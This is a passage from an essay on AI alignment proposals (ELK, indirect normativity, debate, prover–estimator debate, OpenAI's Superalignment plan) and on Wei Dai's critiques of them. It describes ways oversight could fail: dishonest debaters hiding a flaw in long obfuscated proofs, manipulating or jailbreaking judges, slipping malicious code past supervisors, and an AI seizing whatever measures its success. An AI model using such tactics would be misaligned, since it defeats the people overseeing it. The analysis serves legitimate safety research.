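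He mentioned three options. They could reflect in isolation until they were wise enough to judge who was safe to talk to, perhaps by examining the other person's history. They could deal only with people they trusted. Or they could commit early to avoiding things like powerful AI advisers, although he thought the time for such commitments was quickly passing.

Each of these has a serious drawback. People who reflect alone miss criticism that might have exposed their mistakes. A trusted friend can sincerely repeat a bad argument that came from someone else's AI. A group that gives up AI advisers may fall behind rivals who keep them. In a later discussion of the report, Christiano described his plan as something like a list of influences that people would approve in advance. He acknowledged Dai's point that this may be hard, because people develop their views through social life, where they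 also compete with one another. This can make it difficult to tell the influences they want from manipulation by people with AI advisers.

Christiano and colleagues had already noticed a related problem. Suppose people reason well only in the kind of air they are used to, and slightly different air slowly drives them mad. An AI that compared many possible atmospheres would find that most lead to madness, and the filter would discount the sane result. They suggest giving more weight to conditions like those people have always lived in. That is sensible for air, but much less helpful for a new moral argument, which may be valuable because nobody has heard it before.

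Christiano's explanation satisfied Dai, who had thought the appendix was attempting something more ambitious. Dai suggested adding a note that the scheme was not designed to block manipulation while letting helpful arguments through. The exchange shows a limit of ELK but does not refute it. The authors had never offered ELK as a way to make AI philosophically competent, and a reporter that reveals a tampered camera would be useful whatever people later decided about ethics. But their wider plan still depends on people being able to distinguish sound arguments from merely persuasive ones, and people would have to develop that ability while powerful AIs may be trying to influence them.

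### Letting a later self decide

Dai's other thread was about who ultimately decides what is good. An AI that plans ahead needs a way to compare the outcomes of its actions, such as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. People today cannot score the distant future well, so the second appendix uses indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process for working out what is good instead of specifying the good directly.

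The process is a chain of delegation:

1. A person compares versions of themselves who might exist tomorrow, for example one if the AI locks the door and another if it does not. With ELK, the person can ask simple questions about them, such as whether they are safe and have eaten. The person then chooses which one should make the next choice.
2. The AI predicts whom that later person would choose, whom the next would choose, and so on for many steps. Anyone in the chain can choose another person or a machine.
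3. The AI chooses today's action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

Each person only has to judge a short step, and those near the end may be much wiser than anyone alive today. The AI needs to keep people safe and gain influence that they can use once they know what they want, but it does not need to predict their conclusions in detail.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" admits that small mistakes could lead the chain astray, but says that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people already make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow. The comparison is less reassuring if AI makes the world change faster or makes persuasion more effective. Christiano acknowledged in the later discussion that, even without alignment worries, it is not easy for people to become the kind of people they would want to defer to, and he did not have much confidence that they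 would do it well.

Dai asked how the new scheme improved on the one Christiano had proposed almost ten years earlier in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The earlier scheme defined utility as the output of a computer program that would have to run for an extremely long time. Christiano had not considered it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

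Dai had pointed out in 2012 that an AI might be able to gain power even if it couldn't reason about such an abstract definition. Christiano also worried that the program relied on hypothetical people who were very unlike real ones and might reach bad or simply different conclusions. The new scheme relies on people living in the real world under their AI's protection, and it requires predictions that should be easy for an AI capable of seeking power.

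Dai doubted that these predictions would always be easy. A chain of choices could lead to a person in a world that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can seek power by understanding only the likely futures, so it might have no idea what someone in an improbable one would say. Christiano replied that he wanted to delegate only to people very similar to those who would actually exist, partly because very alien people would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. This restriction is sensible, but there must be some way to enforce it, because people who choose their favourite from a large set of possible successors may well choose an unusual one.

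Dai's second doubt was about the last person in the chain, who would presumably be busy with their own life. He questioned how the AI could get that person's opinion on what someone in the distant past should do. It could put a copy of them in a virtual world and explain the situation, but the copy would then know it was not living in the real world. Christiano had hoped to avoid this, because he wanted nobody in the process to realise they were helping to define the utility function.

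Christiano answered that the AI would ideally ask people only what they wanted for their own future. Suppose they want to restore a ruined ecosystem, but their AI did not gather enough resources for it in earlier decades. In its planning, the AI would count this as a failure and consider different earlier actions. The people would never have to judge those actions, or know that the AI was about to reconsider them.

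He did not think the strongest version of this idea would work. People might become wiser and realise something had gone wrong in their past, but keep quiet because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different future, in which they would never exist. If the mistake was in their own early thinking, Christiano considered this a problem for any approach. If the AI had behaved badly and they were too selfish to want the past undone, the problem was more specific to his scheme.

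People might also look for signs that a possible future was their own and prefer it for that reason. The AI would then have less reason to gather resources for them, because they would approve of their future even if the AI had failed to do so. Christiano feared that restoring this incentive would mean giving up the scheme's main protection against manipulation, which is that the people who judge a future do not live in it. Without that separation, an AI could raise its score by manipulating people into being satisfied. He left the problem open, though he thought it was even worse for many other ways of defining human values.

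## Debate: can human judges settle philosophical questions?

ELK would leave people to judge philosophical arguments for themselves. Debate would give them some help, because a second AI earns its reward by exposing what is wrong with the first one's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AIs on a game with simple rules:

1. Two AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
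2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the reply that is hardest to answer, so this one line of argument is evidence about all the others they might have followed, even though neither has listed everything that matters about the two places. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play a single game.

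Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The mathematical argument for this assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice claims to know the number of primes below a billion. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They then split that half in the same way, and after about 30 halvings they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. Such debates can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks proposed answers is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

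Voting among several judges can reduce random mistakes. If each judge is wrong about one small step in ten, purely at random, a majority of three is wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. Voting does not correct a false belief that all three share, just as consulting copies does not correct one in HCH. Irving and colleagues worried about shared false beliefs because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They thought debate would work above some threshold of judging ability, and that only experiments could show whether people were above it.

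"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which the judge, a small neural network, had to identify a handwritten digit from only six of the picture's pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a dishonest debater chose them. This is good evidence that debate can help a weak judge when the question has a definite answer and nobody can lie about the pixels. But the paper acknowledges that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

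### If the argument has no end

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which he later said the debate paper had largely inspired, gives a reason for that doubt. Dai suggests that philosophy is what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. Machine-learning systems tend to respond to unfamiliar inputs more or less at random, whereas people can sometimes notice that they are confused and reason their way to a principled answer. This kind of reasoning may work for any problem, but it is very slow, and some questions have stayed open for thousands of years.

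A mathematical proof settles a question, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing mistakes. Dai thought there may be no fixed number of rounds that is always enough in philosophy. He compared it to an imaginary computer that can keep revising its output. The computer counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops at the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether the latest revision was the last.

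This matters for debate because training has to stop each game somewhere and reward a winner. Irving and colleagues required that by the final statement, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind, and they noted that developers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion during the game. Dai's comparison suggests that a settled opinion is not enough. One commenter on his essay gave the example of knowledge, which, by the usual account, philosophers had long defined as justified true belief. A judge in 1960 might have kept accepting that definition through any number of rounds, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. In a well-known case of this type, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and justified, but it seems wrong to call it knowledge.

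The hope behind debate is that a very capable AI might have found Gettier's objection at once. The proposal also partly addresses questions that remain too hard, by rewarding a debater for admitting ignorance and successfully defending the admission. Developers would notice if the AIs admitted ignorance all the time, but they might not notice a case where an AI should have done so and its opponent could not show why.

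Dai also doubted that an AI could learn philosophy by imitating human judges. He divided philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both over time. Machine learning might capture the evaluating, and developers could then search for the arguments that score best. But there are few examples of people proposing good new ideas, and the changes happen inside people's heads. Dai did not see how anyone could be confident that leaving those parts out would be safe. One commenter suggested improving models of philosophical reasoning until they agreed with one another and with careful human thinkers. Dai replied that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

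### A false proof of a hundred steps

Debate has another difficulty that would arise even if every question had a definite answer. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI ran debates in which people played all the parts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the physics puzzles they used, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes, but dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited ambiguous words. To prevent this, the researchers let each debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy did not know how the argument had gone since, so a liar who kept changing the meaning of a word would give inconsistent answers. (People can't be copied, so teams of two stood in for the copies.)

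They had no such remedy for obfuscated arguments, as Barnes and Christiano call them in *Debate update*. Suppose a dishonest AI offers a 100-step proof of a false conclusion, with exactly one wrong step. Both AIs know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. If the honest AI has to attack one step, it will pick a sound one 99 times out of 100, and the judge will side with the dishonest AI. Checking ten steps at random finds the mistake only one time in ten. Checking all 100 would work, but in a realistic case each step may need a long argument of its own.

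Now suppose the proof is correct and the critic is dishonest. The critic says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't say where. The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases: a long argument whose steps look fine, and a vague objection to it. A judge who trusts every argument that survives criticism will accept flawed proofs, and one who distrusts long arguments will reject correct ones.

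These arguments are not hard to make. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, and says that the answer follows from it. They then defend that claim in the same way. After ten such choices in support of a wrong answer, about five of the claims will be false on average, and the debater can use these false claims as premises. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. The honest debater has trouble answering because experts, like the translators in Dai's 2018 example, often can't put what they know into steps that a layperson can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same problem for AIs, whose short calculations may become impossibly long when rewritten so that people can judge them.

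This problem affects both amplification and debate, but it is different from Dai's philosophical objection. A judge with enough time could check all 100 steps of the false proof and would recognise the mistake. In a philosophical debate, the honest AI might point to the bad step and still fail to persuade the judge that it is wrong.

### OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, the company proposed to start by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. It promised the project 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured and put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*.

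In the LessWrong comments, Dai wrote that public interest in debate and amplification seemed to have fallen a good deal over three years. He asked whether this impression was correct and whether obfuscated arguments were the reason.

Leike did not understand why the problem had changed so many people's minds. He thought there had never been good reason to expect these methods to scale indefinitely, and he did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a serious obstacle for some time in alignment research, the task he cared about most. He also thought Dai was seeing only part of the work. Many people at DeepMind and Anthropic were still optimistic about debate, and most of those working on it rarely posted on the forums. Language models had not yet been good enough to do much more than write critiques.

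Christiano took the long-term problem more seriously. He thought debate and amplification were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, which he was working on, and that obfuscated arguments were a big part of the obstacle. But he had seen little sign that such arguments would be a practical problem for aligning modestly superhuman systems, and he did not think they greatly influenced most people's choice of research. Dai was therefore largely right about the obstacle, but his guess about its effect on the field found little support.

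Both replies depend on using a method with known limits to supervise an AI researcher, which would help find a better method before those limits mattered. Leike wanted to train AIs to report every problem they could find in one another's work. He said the question was whether a smart AI could slip something malicious, such as a piece of code, past a careful supervisor who had help from an equally smart AI. Christiano was more worried about letting AIs carry out actions and then judging the results, because an AI might take control of whatever measured its success. He preferred to evaluate proposed actions on paper, but admitted that this could make the AI less competitive. This disagreement is about competitiveness and the risk of AI taking control, and would exist even if philosophy were easy.

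Dai then asked Christiano who had the burden of proof. In practice, he said, people like him had to produce convincing sceptical arguments if they wanted AI companies to change their plans, since they had little other power. But he suggested that, morally, the companies should need much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build a human-level alignment researcher in four years. If the approach failed, he said, the companies would have either an unaligned AI or the ability to build one very soon, with no way of aligning it.

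Christiano did not answer. The question is a good one because his and Leike's confidence about the near term came partly from the lack of evidence that obfuscated arguments cause trouble in practice. That lack of evidence is a fair reason to continue research that can stop if trouble appears, but a weaker reason to build a system when the evidence of trouble would be that system's failure.

### A safety case and its judges

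By 2025 Irving was at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where he and others tried to set out exactly what debate would have to achieve. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe enough for a particular use. The use they consider is an AI company's own research, in conditions where a few mistakes can do only limited harm.

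The plan relies on a new form of debate designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. A prover, Alice, breaks her conclusion into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, gives each claim a probability instead of finding the false one. In the proof of 100 steps, Bob can say that each step is 99 per cent likely to be right. If the steps are independent, these small doubts add up, as they do over 100 judgements in amplification, and the proof no longer establishes its conclusion. Alice can't show which estimate is wrong, because she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

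The drawback is that Bob could do the same to a correct proof. Prover–estimator debate therefore works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not alter the conclusion. An argument that needs every one of its 100 steps to hold is unstable, while one that needs only most of its 100 separate pieces of evidence is much safer. When an argument is unstable, the protocol gives no answer. This avoids a false answer, but the method would be much less useful if many important questions depended on unstable arguments. The new protocol also loses the protection of cross-examination. A debater could use a word such as "harm" in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one small part might not notice. This is a particular danger in philosophy, where a conclusion can depend heavily on the meaning of a word.

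The safety case also needs "good human input", which means that AIs simulating human judges must usually reward correct answers, without large systematic errors. UK AISI expected this to be one of the hardest parts, and limited the system to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements. The team did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for safety on this basis.

In a comment on 8 May 2025, Dai worried that the debates would push the simulated judges into situations unlike any they had learned from, whether gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose. A simulated judge might then stop behaving like a person, or the person it was imitating might not know what to think either. People deal with such situations by doing philosophy, which is slow and may be hard for an AI to learn.

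Another team member asked why it would not be enough to keep the questions similar and keep retraining the judges while the system was in use. Dai answered that problems could start earlier, while the debaters were being trained. A judge facing a new type of question may give a confused answer or need a very long time to think. A debater might also find a strange input that works on people the way a jailbreak works on a chatbot. A different commenter expected two superhuman debaters to end up competing to manipulate the judge. A team member replied that a debater could lose because of a single manipulative step, which should favour honesty, but was unsure whether it would.

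### Using a theory within its limits

Irving broadly agreed with Dai's concerns. His team was looking for protocols that rely on people usually being right about ordinary questions, and that output uncertainty when a debate moves too far from such questions. He also suggested writing parts of a subject as formal rules, which people could check on familiar cases and then rely on in harder ones. He admitted that debate would not be competitive if people needed AI advice mostly on unfamiliar questions and the debaters could not build up to those from familiar ones.

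Dai said this was exactly his concern. He did not think formal rules would help, because philosophy progresses too slowly for anyone to establish quickly that the rules are right. Decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction, had both looked good at first but turned out to have flaws.

Irving thought both theories had stood the test of time like Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still works over a very wide range. Dai had two objections. The first was that human philosophy depends on the path it takes. People accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, as the long split between analytic and continental philosophy seems to show. He hoped that people could still make progress if left to themselves, but thought the process too fragile to withstand much outside pressure. His second objection was that people know some questions on which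 their theories fail, but can't define the range in which they succeed. An AI that used Newtonian physics for every physics question would be disastrous, he argued, especially if it had enemies.

In reply, Irving considered the hard case where AIs have discovered a better theory but can't convey it to people even with the best methods of oversight. People would still know something about where they had tested the old theory, so a debater could win by showing that a question lies outside that range. This should be much easier than explaining the new theory. The limits of Newtonian physics began to appear long before relativity and quantum mechanics replaced it, and Irving thought philosophy was in a similar position, with known cases where the older theories fail but no clear successor.

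Irving accepted that this caps capability, because the AIs would know things that people could not use. Suppose two companies' AIs are negotiating a binding agreement, and the best terms depend on a decision theory that people do not yet understand. The AI trained by debate reports that the question is beyond the known limits, while its rival goes ahead and gains the advantage. He agreed that the cap would be fatal in a world where only perfect solutions win, but thought there was a chance of avoiding that world. He gave Dai's worries a lower probability than Dai did, "but not that low".

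The comparison with physics is weakest on the point that matters most to Irving's argument. Physicists can measure how far a new case is from the ones they have tested, in units such as speed or energy. Philosophers have puzzles that defeat particular theories, such as Newcomb's problem, but no similar scale. A judge may therefore be unable to tell that a question has crossed the line, and a debater who wanted an answer could argue that it had not. Dai replied only that decision theory was far more confusing than Irving suggested, and offered to talk about it.

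Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, thought the focus on philosophy was misplaced. He distinguished questions whose right answer takes a lot of work to find from questions that have no right answer and require people to weigh their intuitions and decide what they want. The first group could be a problem for debate, but he expected that problem to appear sooner in technical subjects and hoped for solutions that would work in any subject. He put ethics and decision theory in the second group. Soto sympathised with the fear that people might solve intent alignment and then waste most of the future's value by deliberating badly, but called it "totally orthogonal" to making debate work.

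This is a fair description of the safety case, which leaves value judgements out. It does not answer Dai's wider charge, and Soto did not say it did. AI could corrupt people's values even if there are no right answers in ethics. Value judgements may also be hard to keep out, because the system in the safety case would help researchers decide which directions to prioritise. For alignment research, that means deciding which dangers matter most and how much risk is acceptable.
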